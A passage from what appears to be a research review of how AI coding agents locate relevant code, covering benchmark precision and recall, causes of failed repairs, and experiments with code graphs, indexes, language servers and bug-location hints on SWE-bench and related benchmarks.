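Precision is higher partly because the reference set is larger, with about four hand-marked files per task. If an agent opened eight files and found 73% of these four, its precision would be about 0.36, three times SWE-Agent's precision in TRAJEVAL.

The other reason is that *CONTEXTBENCH* calculates precision from a list of used code that the agent had to give before submitting a patch, not from everything it read. The instructions also told the agent to leave out tests and documentation. An agent could therefore open 20 files, list three, and still get perfect precision. The 0.71 for mini-SWE-agent means that GPT-5 was fairly good at picking out the relevant files afterwards, not that 71% of the files it opened were relevant.

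The researchers also logged what agents inspected during the run and compared it with the final lists. GPT-5 left out 18% of the relevant code it had seen, Claude Sonnet 4.5 left out 20%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 left out 43% to 44%. *CONTEXTBENCH* treats this code as retrieved but unused, and suggests that the loss explains why the last two models solved fewer tasks. But the lists are the models' own accounts of what mattered, and code left out of them could still have influenced the patches.

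Higher precision didn't come with a higher resolve rate. Prometheus had the lowest precision and resolved the most tasks, although differences of a few points on 500 tasks could be due to chance. Among the four models, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest file precision, 0.75, and the lowest resolve rate, 36.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest recall, 0.72, and the highest resolve rate, 53.0%. Four models are too few to establish a general rule, and better models may be better at both finding and fixing code. Still, these results don't suggest that more precise reading alone would help an agent solve more tasks.

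### How often missing files explain a failure

Reading the right files doesn't guarantee a correct fix. Kim and colleagues assigned each failed run to the first stage at which the agent's recall fell below one half. If it never fell that low, they put the run in a fourth group, in which the agent changed the right functions but wrote the wrong code. These are the shares of failed runs with SWE-Agent:

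| Model and benchmark | Missed the files | Missed the functions | Edited the wrong functions | Wrote the wrong code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, SWE-bench Verified | 7% | 4% | 21% | 68% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, SWE-bench Verified | 9% | 11% | 13% | 67% |
| GPT-5, PolyBench Verified | 19% | 41% | 9% | 31% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, PolyBench Verified | 28% | 40% | 11% | 21% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the better models usually fail after they have found the right place. Majgaonkar and colleagues found something similar for the older agents they studied, whose final patches changed the right files in 72% to 81% of failed runs. But the pattern doesn't hold on PolyBench, where 60% of GPT-5's failures came from not seeing enough of the changed files or functions. PolyBench covers four programming languages and SWE-bench Verified only Python, so it is risky to conclude from SWE-bench Verified that finding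 code is a solved problem.

The threshold of one half is also lenient. If a patch changes two files and the agent opens only one, its recall is 0.5, which is enough to pass the Search stage. When Kim and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.7, the share of GPT-5's SWE-bench Verified failures caused by missed files rose from 7% to 18%.

The researchers then examined 914 SWE-Agent failures in the "wrong code" group on SWE-bench Verified. In 40% of them, the agent reached the right code but later abandoned or spoiled its own work, a pattern they call coherence collapse. In a Matplotlib task, GPT-5 made the same import change as the developers, then broke the fix with another change 22 turns later. In five runs, the agent had a patch identical to the developers' and then overwrote it. The researchers submitted those five earlier patches to the benchmark, and all passed.

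The evidence is mixed on whether agents would spoil fewer fixes if they read less and their runs were shorter. Nearly correct fixes that the agent later spoiled made up about 10% of these failures in both short and long runs. Repeated edits that never settled on a fix made up 53% in the longest quarter of runs, compared with 11% in the shortest. But an agent that is stuck keeps going, so the failed edits may have caused the long runs rather than resulted from their length.

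### Confirming that a file is relevant

An agent may open the right file without recognizing it. Kim and colleagues tested whether this matters by running GPT-5 in SWE-Agent on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Whenever the agent opened a file that the reference patch changes, the software added a message confirming that the file was relevant. The agent still had to find the file and could read anything else.

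GPT-5 opened at least one such file in 490 of the 500 tasks. With the confirmation, its resolve rate rose from 66.0% to 70.6%, a statistically significant gain. The model seems to have had a milder version of the problem that Parnin and Orso saw in students, who often didn't recognize the faulty statement when they reached it.

Nobody can give this confirmation on a new bug, because it depends on knowing the fix. The researchers therefore tried a substitute based on the other six models' runs. A file counted as relevant if enough of those models had opened it:

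| Minimum number of other models that opened the file | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 6 | 35% | 96% |
| 3 of 6 | 52% | 94% |
| 4 of 6 | 67% | 92% |
| 5 of 6 | 76% | 86% |

The resolve rate rose to 69.0% when the three-model rule triggered the messages. GPT-5 solved 39 tasks it had previously failed and failed 24 it had previously solved, a net gain of 15 that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). About half of the files that met the rule were not in the patch, and a false confirmation sometimes led the agent to edit the wrong place.

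These lists may be more useful for limiting what an agent reads than for confirming what it has found. Files that at least two models opened include 96% of the changed files, and at 35% precision the list is probably only about four files long. Few of the localizers in the previous section do as well. However, producing the list requires six full runs. The models may also agree partly because they remember these public tasks, which wouldn't help them on private code.

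### Larger changes and the cost of searching

Most of the tasks described so far need changes to one or two files. *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger changes. The benchmark contains 100 proposals for new features in large projects such as the Python interpreter and Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The repositories average 2.4 million lines of code, and the developers' changes average 65 files. The researchers tested 28 agents, pairing six models from 2026 with five agent programs and leaving out two combinations that didn't work.

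Of the existing files these agents inspected, 16% to 36% were ones that the developers had changed. The agents found 46% to 86% of the changed files, so they read many unchanged files and still missed a substantial share of the changed ones. They were more selective about which files they edited, but missed even more of the files that needed editing. Apart from one agent that often timed out, 65% to 80% of the files they edited were correct, and these made up 37% to 65% of the files that needed editing.

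Finding code was also the largest part of the work. It took 60% of the turns before an agent's first complete attempt. Over the whole run, it used 52% of the newly processed input tokens and 45% of the generated tokens. Testing and checking used another 26% of the input, and editing used 20%. In runs by the developers of SWE-Pruner, a tool that trims what agents read, finding code used 76% of tokens. The shares for finding code are upper limits on what a better reading list could save, since an agent must still read the code it will change.

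Peng and colleagues also gave three of the agents a list of the files in the developers' solution and a description of the interfaces to build. This raised their resolve rates by 16 to 22 points. The rate for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code rose from 14% to 34%, but the agent took about as many turns (168, up from 166) and cost about the same. We can't credit the gain to the file list alone, because the interface descriptions also specified much of the design.

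### When agents read too little

An agent working on the same repository over several requests may gradually stop looking at the existing code. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 75 series of five programming requests. Each request required new functions that could build on code in the repository and on the agent's work from earlier requests. The agent's files stayed in place between requests, but each request started a new session with no memory of the previous conversation.

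The researchers counted a repository function as relevant if the reference solution called it, and as read if the agent saw at least one line of it. Agents read an average of 83.6% of the relevant functions on the first request and 35.4% by the fifth. The share fell by at least 38 percentage points for each of the eight combinations of model and agent program.

Some of this reading may have become less necessary. The agents' earlier code already called parts of the repository, so they could see how to use a function without opening its file. They called about 65% of the relevant repository functions on the first request and 61% on the fifth, a much smaller drop than in reading. The share of tests they passed barely changed.

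Code quality did suffer. By the fifth request, 51% of the series contained at least one function that repeated most of the logic of an existing one, compared with 14% after the first. This share cannot fall, because a series stays counted once it has a duplicate. But it shows a problem with skipping code that a resolve rate can miss. An agent may write a working copy of a function instead of calling the original, leaving developers with two versions to maintain.

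Reading dropped more steeply when agents had notes on their earlier work. From the second request onwards, each request listed the functions the agent had already written, with a short description of each. Ma and colleagues tested the effect of this list with the model Qwen3.7-plus in OpenCode. The share of relevant repository functions the agent read fell from 77% on the first request to 16% on the fifth with the list, and to 47% without it. The list also cut the average number of files the agent viewed, searched or listed per request from 27.7 to 13.5. The agent resolved 30.4% of requests with or without the list.

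These tasks asked for new functions, so the numbers may not carry over to bug fixes. The result still matters for advisory limits, which list likely files but let the agent read the rest of the repository, because an agent that trusts the list may stop exploring and miss code the list left out. Tests of advisory lists should record both what the agent reads outside the list and whether it solves the task.

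## Experiments that give the agent a code graph or index

Researchers test whether a structural tool, one that shows how parts of the code are connected, changes what an agent reads. They run the agent with and without the tool and keep the model, instructions and tasks the same, so a consistent difference in resolve rate, tokens, precision or recall should come from the tool.

Chance can distort the comparison, because an agent can take quite different routes on identical runs. Bellam (2026), in *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?*, ran every task five times and found that run-to-run variation made up 65–93% of the variance in a single-run comparison. An extra tool can also change an agent's behaviour regardless of what it returns, as random files did in Qin and Xie's pilot. Bellam therefore added a placebo, a set of tools that looked the same as the real ones but returned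 random functions from the repository. The other experiments in this section had no placebo.

### What a search for callers returns

Suppose an agent wants to change `offset_for` in the calendar library and needs to know what else uses it. A structural tool might return this:

```
offset_for   zones.py, lines 40-58
  called by  parse_time    parse.py:112    offset = offset_for(name)
             format_time   format.py:31    shift = offset_for(zone)
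```

A text search for `offset_for` would find the same two calls, along with the definition, the import lines and any comments that mention the name. The agent might then open `parse.py` and `format.py` to see how the callers use the result. The structural tool's output already includes the two relevant lines, so an agent using it may not need to open either file.

Code graph tools differ in what they return and in whether the agent has to call them separately. *Code Isn't Memory* (Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) tests SuperCoder, a coding agent with a tool that lists a function's callers and callees, with the file path of each and its distance in calls. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes CodeGraph, which can return a function's full source code along with its callers and dependencies, and can list the tests that cover a file. The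 system in *LARGER* (2026) adds related code from the graph to the agent's ordinary searches, so the agent doesn't have to call a separate tool.

What a search tool returns affects how often the agent reads files afterwards. In *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, Xu (2026) tested language servers, the programs behind the "find all references" command in code editors. On six tasks that involved renaming a function across several files, agents given only the locations of the references read files 15.2 times per run. When the tool also returned the lines around each reference, the average fell to 3.2, compared with 4.3 for agents using text search.

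Agents with text search completed all the renames, but agents with the language server completed 67% when it returned locations alone and 83% when it also returned the surrounding lines. In one task, both language server versions missed an old name in a comment, which a language server doesn't count as a reference.

Xu also had Claude Opus 4.8 list every call to each of five functions in the Python library Requests. The language server raised precision from 0.76 to 1.00, but recall stayed at about two thirds and the agent used 19% more tokens. How much the server helped depended mainly on how distinctive the function's name was. In the web framework Hono, agents searching for `parseAccept` as text had a precision of only 0.07, and the server helped a lot. For `decodeBase64`, text search already had perfect precision and the server added nothing. The samples are very small, but the pattern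 makes sense because a distinctive name is easy to find with a text search.

### Finding the right files sooner

Bhola and colleagues tested whether a structural index helps an agent fix bugs. SuperCoder's index combines word search, embedding search and a call graph, and the agent uses it through two tools. The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.7 three times on each of 91 tasks in Go, Java and Python, with and without those tools. They also ran the same model in OpenCode, an independent agent program that relies on text search.

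| Measure | SuperCoder without index | SuperCoder with index | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolve rate | 41.9% | 50.4% | 45.3% |
| Runs with a changed file among the first five files reached | 44.3% | 84.5% | 75.3% |
| Recall in the first five files | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Turns per task | 36.2 | 28.3 | 36.0 |
| Cost per task | $1.19 | $1.15 | $1.32 |

A file counted as reached only once the agent searched for, read or edited it, so appearing in the index's results was not enough. The gain in resolve rate was statistically significant (p = 0.003), but the difference in cost per task was not.

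The index looks less impressive when SuperCoder is compared with OpenCode. Without the index, SuperCoder was much worse than OpenCode at finding files, even though both used the same model. With it, SuperCoder's recall was almost the same as OpenCode's, and its lead in resolve rate could be due to chance (p = 0.087). Much of the benefit may therefore have come from making up for SuperCoder's poor text search. The researchers work at SuperAGI, which develops SuperCoder.

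Bhola and colleagues suggest that the index helps most on changes that span several files. The gap in finding files was widest when the reference patch changed three or more files, but the resolve rate rose most on single-file tasks, from 41.3% to 52.7%, compared with 36.2% to 42.0% on tasks with three or more files. On Python tasks, the agent reached a changed file among its first five files about twice as often with the index, yet its resolve rate rose by only two percentage points. These groups are small, so the differences between them are uncertain, but they fit the evidence from recorded runs that agents often find the right place and still write the wrong code.

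These measures indicate that the agent reached the right files sooner and finished in fewer turns. They don't show whether it read less, because none of them gives the total number of files it opened.

### Seeing the repository as a picture

A graph can also help an agent find its way around when it appears as an image. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Can See Code Repositories*, built a tool called SeeRepo that draws the files, classes and functions connected to whatever the agent asks about. The agent kept its ordinary shell commands. These are the results on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified:

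| Model | Resolve rate without images | With images | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 55.0% | 55.4% | −25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.0% | 48.8% | −22% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 68.8% | 70.6% | +5% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 51.0% | 52.0% | −5% |

In one Astropy task, the agent had to add a file of coordinate conversions modelled on two existing files. With ordinary tools, it took eight steps of searching and reading to find those two files. With SeeRepo, it found their names in two steps, by looking at the folder and then at a subfolder.

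The saving came partly from the graph and partly from showing it as an image. With the same graph as text, GPT-5-mini used 17% fewer input tokens than with no graph, compared with 25% fewer for the image, and its resolve rate was 53.8%. But when the shell commands for navigating and reading code returned images instead of text, GPT-5-mini's resolve rate fell to 41.4% and its input tokens rose by 40%.

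Ma, Chen and colleagues also varied how many hops the graph covered. GPT-5-mini resolved 54.4% of tasks with one hop and 57.2% with four, for only about 4% more input tokens. Widening a graph adds few tokens when it contains names instead of code, so there is less reason to limit the graph to one hop than to limit the files themselves. Timing had a larger effect than the number of hops. The resolve rate fell to 50.0% when the agent could use the graph only while writing the fix. The researchers think that related code distracted the agent once it had already found the right place.

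### Reading part of a file

An agent can save tokens by reading less of each file, even if it opens the same number of files. *CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the usual file viewer with a tool that reads code by name. When the agent opens a large file, the tool lists the file's functions and classes. The agent can then ask for one function and get only that function, in full. A second tool edits code by name, so the agent doesn't have to reproduce the old text exactly.

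In one Django task, the ordinary agent read about 300 lines to find a function and needed 21 steps to locate the target. With the new tools, it read about 50 lines and needed two steps. Both agents fixed the bug. Kim, Hsu and colleagues tested six models on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, using SWE-agent with a repository map in both conditions:

| Model | Resolve rate with ordinary tools | With CODESTRUCT | Change in input tokens |
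|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.0% | 67.2% | −19% |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.4% | 62.0% | −32% |
| GPT-5-nano | 19.6% | 40.4% | +41% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 61.2% | 66.2% | −12% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.8% | 16.0% | −17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2% | 13.0% | −38% |

GPT-5-nano's large gain probably comes more from editing than from reading. With ordinary tools, it submitted no valid patch on 233 tasks, often after failed edits. With CODESTRUCT, that number fell to 36, but the model used more tokens because it kept working on tasks it would otherwise have abandoned.

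The researchers then removed one tool at a time for two of the models. Token counts are totals for all 500 tasks.

| Tools | GPT-5-mini resolve rate | GPT-5-mini input tokens | Qwen3-32B resolve rate | Qwen3-32B input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.4% | 594 million | 14.8% | 366 million |
| Reading and editing by name | 62.0% | 405 million | 16.0% | 302 million |
| Editing by name only | 56.8% | 435 million | 8.2% | 423 million |
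| Reading by name only | 60.6% | 562 million | 12.8% | 292 million |

Removing the reading tool made both models do worse than they did with ordinary tools. On 60 tasks that Qwen3-32B solved with both tools but not without the reading tool, its average run grew from 29 steps to 74, and it ran out of context on 45 of them. These results probably overstate the value of reading by name. According to Kim, Hsu and colleagues, the agent's instructions still assumed that it could read that way, so it searched less coherently than an agent whose tools all matched.

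GPT-5-mini kept most of its token savings without the reading tool but lost most of them without the editing tool, while Qwen3-32B did the opposite. A drop in tokens therefore doesn't prove that an agent read less code, since failed edits use tokens too.

An agent can sometimes answer questions that don't involve an edit without reading any source code. In *Codebase-Memory*, Vogel, Meyer-Eschenbach and colleagues (2026) built a graph from the syntax trees of a repository's files, with edges for calls, imports, inheritance and files that change together. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 twelve types of question about each of 31 repositories, each in a different programming language. Some questions involved tracing calls or finding the most heavily used functions.

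The agent with the graph used about 1,000 tokens and 2.3 tool calls per question, while an agent that searched and read files used 10,000 tokens and 4.8 calls. The graph agent's answers were worse, averaging 0.83 out of 1 compared with 0.92. It matched or beat the file-reading agent on questions about heavily used functions and their callers in 19 of the 31 languages, but did worse when a question needed the full source. In C code that relied heavily on macros, which the syntax trees don't capture, it scored 0.58 and the file-reading agent scored 1.00.

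The first author graded all the answers, and the experiment didn't include any bug fixes. An agent has to read a function before changing it, so the tenfold saving would be much smaller on a repair task. The graph could still replace some of the reading before the edit, such as checking whether anything else calls the function.

### Searches that lead agents to read more

A better search tool can lead an agent to read more of a codebase. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) compared a plain shell with five other interfaces that gave agents roughly the same abilities. They ran three models ten times on each of 65 tasks with each interface, for 11,700 runs. One interface let the agent describe what it wanted in ordinary language. A second copy of the same model then searched with shell commands and returned relevant code, without using an index or embeddings.

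The reference set here was the files that at least three successful runs had read under every interface. The last column of the table is an estimate, calculated as recall divided by precision, which is proportional to the number of files read.

| Model | Precision, shell → language search | Recall, shell → language search | Approximate change in files read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.94 → 0.89 | 0.41 → 0.45 | +17% |
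| Kimi K2.5 | 0.94 → 0.84 | 0.55 → 0.60 | +22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 → 0.82 | 0.58 → 0.64 | +25% |

All three models found more of the relevant files but also read more irrelevant ones. One likely reason is that their natural-language queries varied more from run to run than their shell searches did. Resolve rates were broadly similar across all six interfaces, so the extra reading brought no clear benefit.

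Precision is far higher here than in TRAJEVAL because the reference set includes files that agents commonly read, whether or not the fix changed them. To check that set, Xu, Saghir and colleagues had people judge 619 file accesses from 30 runs with the help of explanations written by a language model. The judges rated 93% of the accesses as helpful for resolving the issue. The explanations may have made their ratings too generous, but the result is some evidence that many of the unchanged files agents read are useful.

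Another interface had the agent write Python code for every action. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 55 steps per task instead of 80, and the other two models also took far fewer steps. But the tools' total output fell by only 12% for Sonnet and rose slightly for the others. The agents read about as much as before, but with fewer steps, the models reprocessed their earlier context less often.

A small comparison on Kubernetes also found that retrieval could add to the text an agent reads. In April 2026, an engineer writing for the blog of the CNCF, which hosts Kubernetes, gave Claude Opus 4.6 nine of the project's bug reports. One version of the agent could use only an index that combined word and embedding search. Another could search only a local copy of the code, and a third could use both but had to query the index first.

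| Agent's access | Average time | Model calls | New input tokens | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index only | 1 min 16 s | 4 | 44,000 | 187,000 |
| Local search only | 2 min 24 s | 6 | 23,000 | 189,000 |
| Index, then local search | 2 min 25 s | 8 | 27,000 | 264,000 |

The index-only agent was fastest, but it read almost twice as much new text as the agent with local search. The agent with both tools cost the most because it made more calls. All three versions also missed related changes. On one networking bug, for example, each fixed the main fault but left out necessary changes in `proxier.go`.

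Nine bugs are too few to establish which method is better. The five-minute limit may have cut some searches short, and the fixes used for grading were still under review. Requiring agents to query the index first also made the combined version look more expensive than it might be in normal use, because in earlier trials agents with both tools skipped the index when the issue named specific files.

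### Which models and tasks benefit

Small models have the most to gain from help with searching, but they don't always use what they find. Bellam tested nine open-weight models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on 500 Python tasks from SWE-bench that are not in the Verified subset. Each model had to name the functions to change, without writing a fix. The basic set of tools let models search text, read files and list folders. The full set added embedding search and two tools for exploring a code graph.

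| Model | All needed functions named: basic tools | Full tools | All needed functions seen: basic tools | Full tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9% | 17% | 27% | 51% |
| Qwen3-4B | 11% | 21% | 37% | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29% | 31% | 63% | 70% |

The largest model gained only two points because its text searches already found most of the needed code. That gain narrowly missed the study's threshold for statistical significance. With the extra tools, the smaller models retrieved much more of the needed code but often failed to name it. The placebo tools didn't help and made two small models worse, so the real tools' benefit came from the code they returned.

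Almost all of that benefit came from embedding search. Adding the graph tools to embedding search clearly helped only one of the nine models name the right functions. LocAgent's graph also added little to keyword search for choosing files.

How well an agent already searches is probably a better guide than the size of its model to how much a code graph or index will help. When Bellam gave the 32-billion-parameter model a plain shell instead of the basic search tools, it found the needed code about half as often without the structural tools, and adding them improved its score by ten points instead of two or three. Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger model, also gained from the index in SuperCoder, where it searched poorly without one.

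Xu found that strong models rarely choose structural tools when the issue already names the code. On six such issues, the language server increased token use by 6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 118% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, though Sonnet's increase was only about 700 tokens. It reduced token use by 26% for the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. When the agents could choose between text search and the language server, they used the server for at most 6% of their searches, but for about half on tasks that involved finding every call to a function.

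Structural tools often reduce the number of steps an agent takes and let it read one function instead of a whole file. There is little evidence that agents with these tools open fewer files, and broad searches can make them open more. The tools are most worth adding when an agent searches poorly with text alone, or when a task involves tracing many uses of a function with a common name. When a strong model has good text search and the issue names the faulty code, they are more likely to add to what the agent reads than to replace any of it.

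## Experiments that tell the agent where the bug is

Code graphs and indexes help an agent search for itself. A localizer can also do the search beforehand and give the agent the result. In these experiments, researchers add a list of likely files, functions or lines to the agent's instructions. For the calendar bug, the addition might look like this:

```
These locations may contain the fault:
  zones.py   offset_for
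  parse.py   parse_time
```

In most of the experiments, the list guides the agent but doesn't restrict it, so the agent can read `offset_for`, decide that it is correct and look elsewhere. As with the code graphs, researchers compare runs with and without the list.

### True and predicted locations

Some experiments take the bug locations from the reference patch, so they are exactly the places the developers changed. Papers call these gold or oracle locations, and this section calls them true locations. Nobody has them for a new bug, but experiments that use them show roughly how much a perfect localizer could help. Other experiments use the output of a real localizer, including its mistakes, to show what the technique can do today.

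This ceiling is rough because other fixes may also work. *From Finding to Fixing* (Shi, Yang and Chen, 2026) compared successful patches that the same model wrote for the same bug in different runs. On SWE-bench Verified, the patches changed different sets of files in 11.6% of cases and different lines in 39.3%. A list of true locations also leaves out code that the agent should read but not change.

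### How many bugs true locations fix

Three studies gave the true bug locations to quite different systems. Shi and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna in mini-SWE-agent, a small agent program whose only tool is a shell. *Loc2Repair* (Al Awad and Ivanov, 2026) used the same program with three open-weight models.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Localization*, tested three fixed pipelines, Agentless, KGCompass and ExpeRepair, all running DeepSeek-V3. A fixed pipeline selects code, puts it into a prompt and has the model write a patch, rather than letting the model explore the repository freely. KGCompass selects functions using a graph of the repository, and ExpeRepair adds lessons from past repairs to the prompt.

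| System | Model | Hint | Resolve rate without hint | With true locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | GPT-5.6 Luna | Files | 73.4% | 74.2% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Qwen3.5-35B | Files | 53.4% | 60.8% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Gemma 4 26B | Files | 43.2% | 49.8% |
| mini-SWE-agent | GLM-4.7 | Files | 37.4% | 46.6% |
| Agentless | DeepSeek-V3 | Files and lines | 28.0% | 40.3% |
| KGCompass | DeepSeek-V3 | Files and lines | 29.3% | 43.0% |
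| ExpeRepair | DeepSeek-V3 | Files and lines | 32.7% | 39.0% |

The first four rows are for SWE-bench Verified and the last three for SWE-bench Lite. Every system improved, but Al Awad and Ivanov's three models still failed on 196 to 267 of the 500 tasks, and the pipelines failed on well over half of their tasks. This fits TRAJEVAL's breakdown of failures on Verified, where GPT-5 usually changed the right functions but wrote the wrong code.

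Sepidband, Taherkhani and colleagues (2026), in *RGFL*, looked more closely at what was missing. They took 209 bugs that their own version of Agentless had failed to fix and compared its choices with the reference patches. It had picked the wrong file for 28 bugs, the wrong function or class for 111, and the wrong lines for 175, with many bugs in more than one group. They then corrected one level at a time:

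| Correction | Bugs with that error | Fixed after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| True files | 28 | 14 |
| True files and functions | 111 | 29 |
| True files, functions and lines | 175 | 33 |

Choosing the wrong file was the least common error, but correcting it helped most often. Most failures had other causes, which is encouraging for limiting which files an agent reads. But the benefit of correcting the file also shows how much a single missing file can hurt a system that has no way to find it.

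The pipelines' results depend on how the prompt presents the locations. When Zhao and colleagues gave all three pipelines a common format for the final repair step, Agentless resolved 37.0% of the bugs with true locations. When they also standardized how the prompt presented those locations, Agentless resolved 51.0%. DeepSeek-V3 can therefore resolve more bugs with the right location than the 39% to 43% in the table.

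Context beyond the changed lines can also help. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues let Agentless make ten attempts at each bug and counted the bug as solved if any attempt passed. With true locations alone, it solved 51.0%. Adding the functions and issue information that KGCompass selected raised this to 60.7%, while the same amount of meaningless filler left it at 51.0%. Irrelevant code could do serious harm. When the researchers added a long block of material from another issue in the same repository, the share solved fell to 21.0%.

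Security flaws are even harder to fix. *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 230 known vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python programs, and supplied the vulnerable functions in the prompt. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed 52. The best agent, SWE-agent with the same model, received the same functions and fixed 53, or 23%.

Wei and colleagues also tested line hints within those functions. They gave the model the exact buggy lines, a line within five lines of them, a line further away, or no hint. They conclude that accurate localization matters for repair. But the model already has the function, so this tests whether it attends to the right part of a short text, which is much easier than finding a file in a repository.

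### Bugs that got worse with the right location

True locations don't help every bug. In Al Awad and Ivanov's 1,500 pairs of runs, the true files turned 230 failures into successes and 114 successes into failures. The three pipelines show the same pattern:

| Pipeline | Fixed only with true locations | Fixed only without them |
|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 46 | 9 |
| KGCompass | 54 | 13 |
| ExpeRepair | 43 | 24 |

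Some of the losses must be due to chance, since a second run without a hint would also fail on some bugs that the first run fixed. Neither study repeated its runs, so the number is unknown. In 42 of the 46 pipeline losses, the system had already found at least some of the right lines without the hint. The true locations added little new information, but they changed the prompt, which changed the patch.

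A correct hint can also be too narrow. Sepidband and colleagues selected 70 bugs that their pipeline couldn't fix even when given the correct function. For each bug, the pipeline had originally found the right file but the wrong function. When given only the correct file, it fixed nine. In one of these, from Django, the developers had added a method called `get_group_by_cols` with an extra parameter, `alias`. Given the whole file, the model copied the pattern of the surrounding code and included the parameter. When the prompt emphasized particular functions, the model left it out and the patch failed. Some of the nine may have benefited from another attempt, but the Django case is a plausible reason to point an agent to a file and let it read around the suspected function.

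### What real localizers add

Shi and colleagues ran the largest test of real localizers. On SWE-bench Verified, they used LocAgent, CoSIL and OrcaLoca, which start from the issue text. On 854 Java bugs from Defects4J, they used three localizers that start from a failing test:

- AutoFL has a language model explore the code that the failing tests run.
- SoapFL picks suspicious files and then suspicious methods within them.
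- FlexFL collects candidates with older techniques, such as coverage scores, and has a language model check them.

They ran each localizer with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-v4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, then gave the localizer's full list to the same model in mini-SWE-agent. Including the runs without a hint, this produced 16,248 trajectories.

None of the six localizers consistently improved repair. In the 18 comparisons, the change in resolve rate ranged from a loss of 4.45 percentage points to a gain of 0.40, and 17 of the 18 changes were losses. None of the changes was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making 18 comparisons. The 17 losses don't prove that the hints did slight harm, because each run without a hint served as the baseline for three localizers, so one lucky baseline would produce three losses at once.

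Accurate lists didn't help much either. When the first location on the list was correct, the change in resolve rate ranged from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 1.7. Poor lists sometimes did more damage. On the 106 tasks where OrcaLoca's list contained no correct location, GPT-5.6 Luna's resolve rate fell from 60.4% to 48.1%. On the 351 tasks where OrcaLoca's first location was correct, it rose only from 79.2% to 80.1%. Bugs that are easy to locate also tend to be easy to fix, so the localizer was most reliable on bugs the agent could usually fix without it.

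Other studies did find gains. Al Awad and Ivanov used two small models, Qwen4B and Gemma4E4B, to predict which files three larger models should fix. The small models ranked a correct file first for only 61% to 65% of tasks. Even so, the combined resolve rate of the larger models rose from 44.7% to 48.9% with one small model's predictions and to 49.1% with the other's. All six pairings of a small and a larger model improved, four of them significantly, though without a correction for multiple comparisons.

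Sepidband and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to improve the localizer in Agentless. For each file that Agentless shortlists, the model explains what the code does and how it might relate to the bug, then ranks the files by these explanations. The share of tasks with a correct file ranked first rose from 71% to 85%, and the number of resolved tasks rose from 258 to 279 of 500. Applying the same method to functions raised the number of resolved tasks to 291. The full method cost about $4.40 per bug, 3.7 times as much as ordinary Agentless.

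Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *SHERLOC*, gave agents a diagnosis along with each location. Their localizer lets a reasoning model view files, search the code, list folders and follow imports for up to 20 turns. It then reports where the fault is, what causes it, how to fix it, which other code is involved and what to test. The researchers gave these reports to five models in two agent programs, on SWE-bench Verified:

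| Repair model | SWE-agent, no hint | SWE-agent, with SHERLOC | OpenHands, no hint | OpenHands, with SHERLOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 38.8% | 49.4% | 38.6% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 45.2% | 53.2% | 44.6% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 44.7% | 54.0% | 49.4% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 63.0% | 63.0% | 61.6% | 62.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 74.4% | 70.4% | 72.2% | 67.2% |

The average gain was 4.4 points. The paper's headline figure of 5.95 points is less useful, because it counts the better of two results for each pair of model and program. In one of the two, GPT-5.2 filtered out bad reports after seeing the reference patch. The strongest repair model, MiniMax-M2.5, lost four points in one program and five in the other, and the five-point loss was statistically significant.

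### How a hint changes the search

The hints in Shi and colleagues' experiment changed where agents looked, even though they didn't raise the resolve rate. Agents given a list almost always began with a file on it. In all 18 comparisons, they reached a file changed by the reference patch sooner than agents without a hint, by an average of 0.1 to 2 steps. But they were no more likely to reach one eventually. Agents did so in 89% to 99% of runs without a hint and in 87% to 99.6% with one.

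The hint had little effect on how much agents read. Without it, agents inspected between two and five source files, on average, before their first edit. The hint lowered this average by 0.15 to 0.94 files in 15 of the 18 comparisons and raised it in the other three, most of all for GPT-5.6 Luna with CoSIL, where it rose from 3.0 to 3.7. A list of suspects can give an agent more files to check. These counts leave out anything the agents read after they began editing.

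When every file on the list was wrong, agents often followed the list at first and then moved on. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-v4 Flash later reached a changed file in 57% to 96% of the runs that had started from a wrong suggestion, compared with 35% to 67% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Shi and colleagues read some of these trajectories to see how agents recovered. In one bug from the Java testing library Mockito, the agent followed the calls from the suggested code to the faulty assignment. Other agents found evidence against the suggested explanation or went back to names mentioned in the issue.

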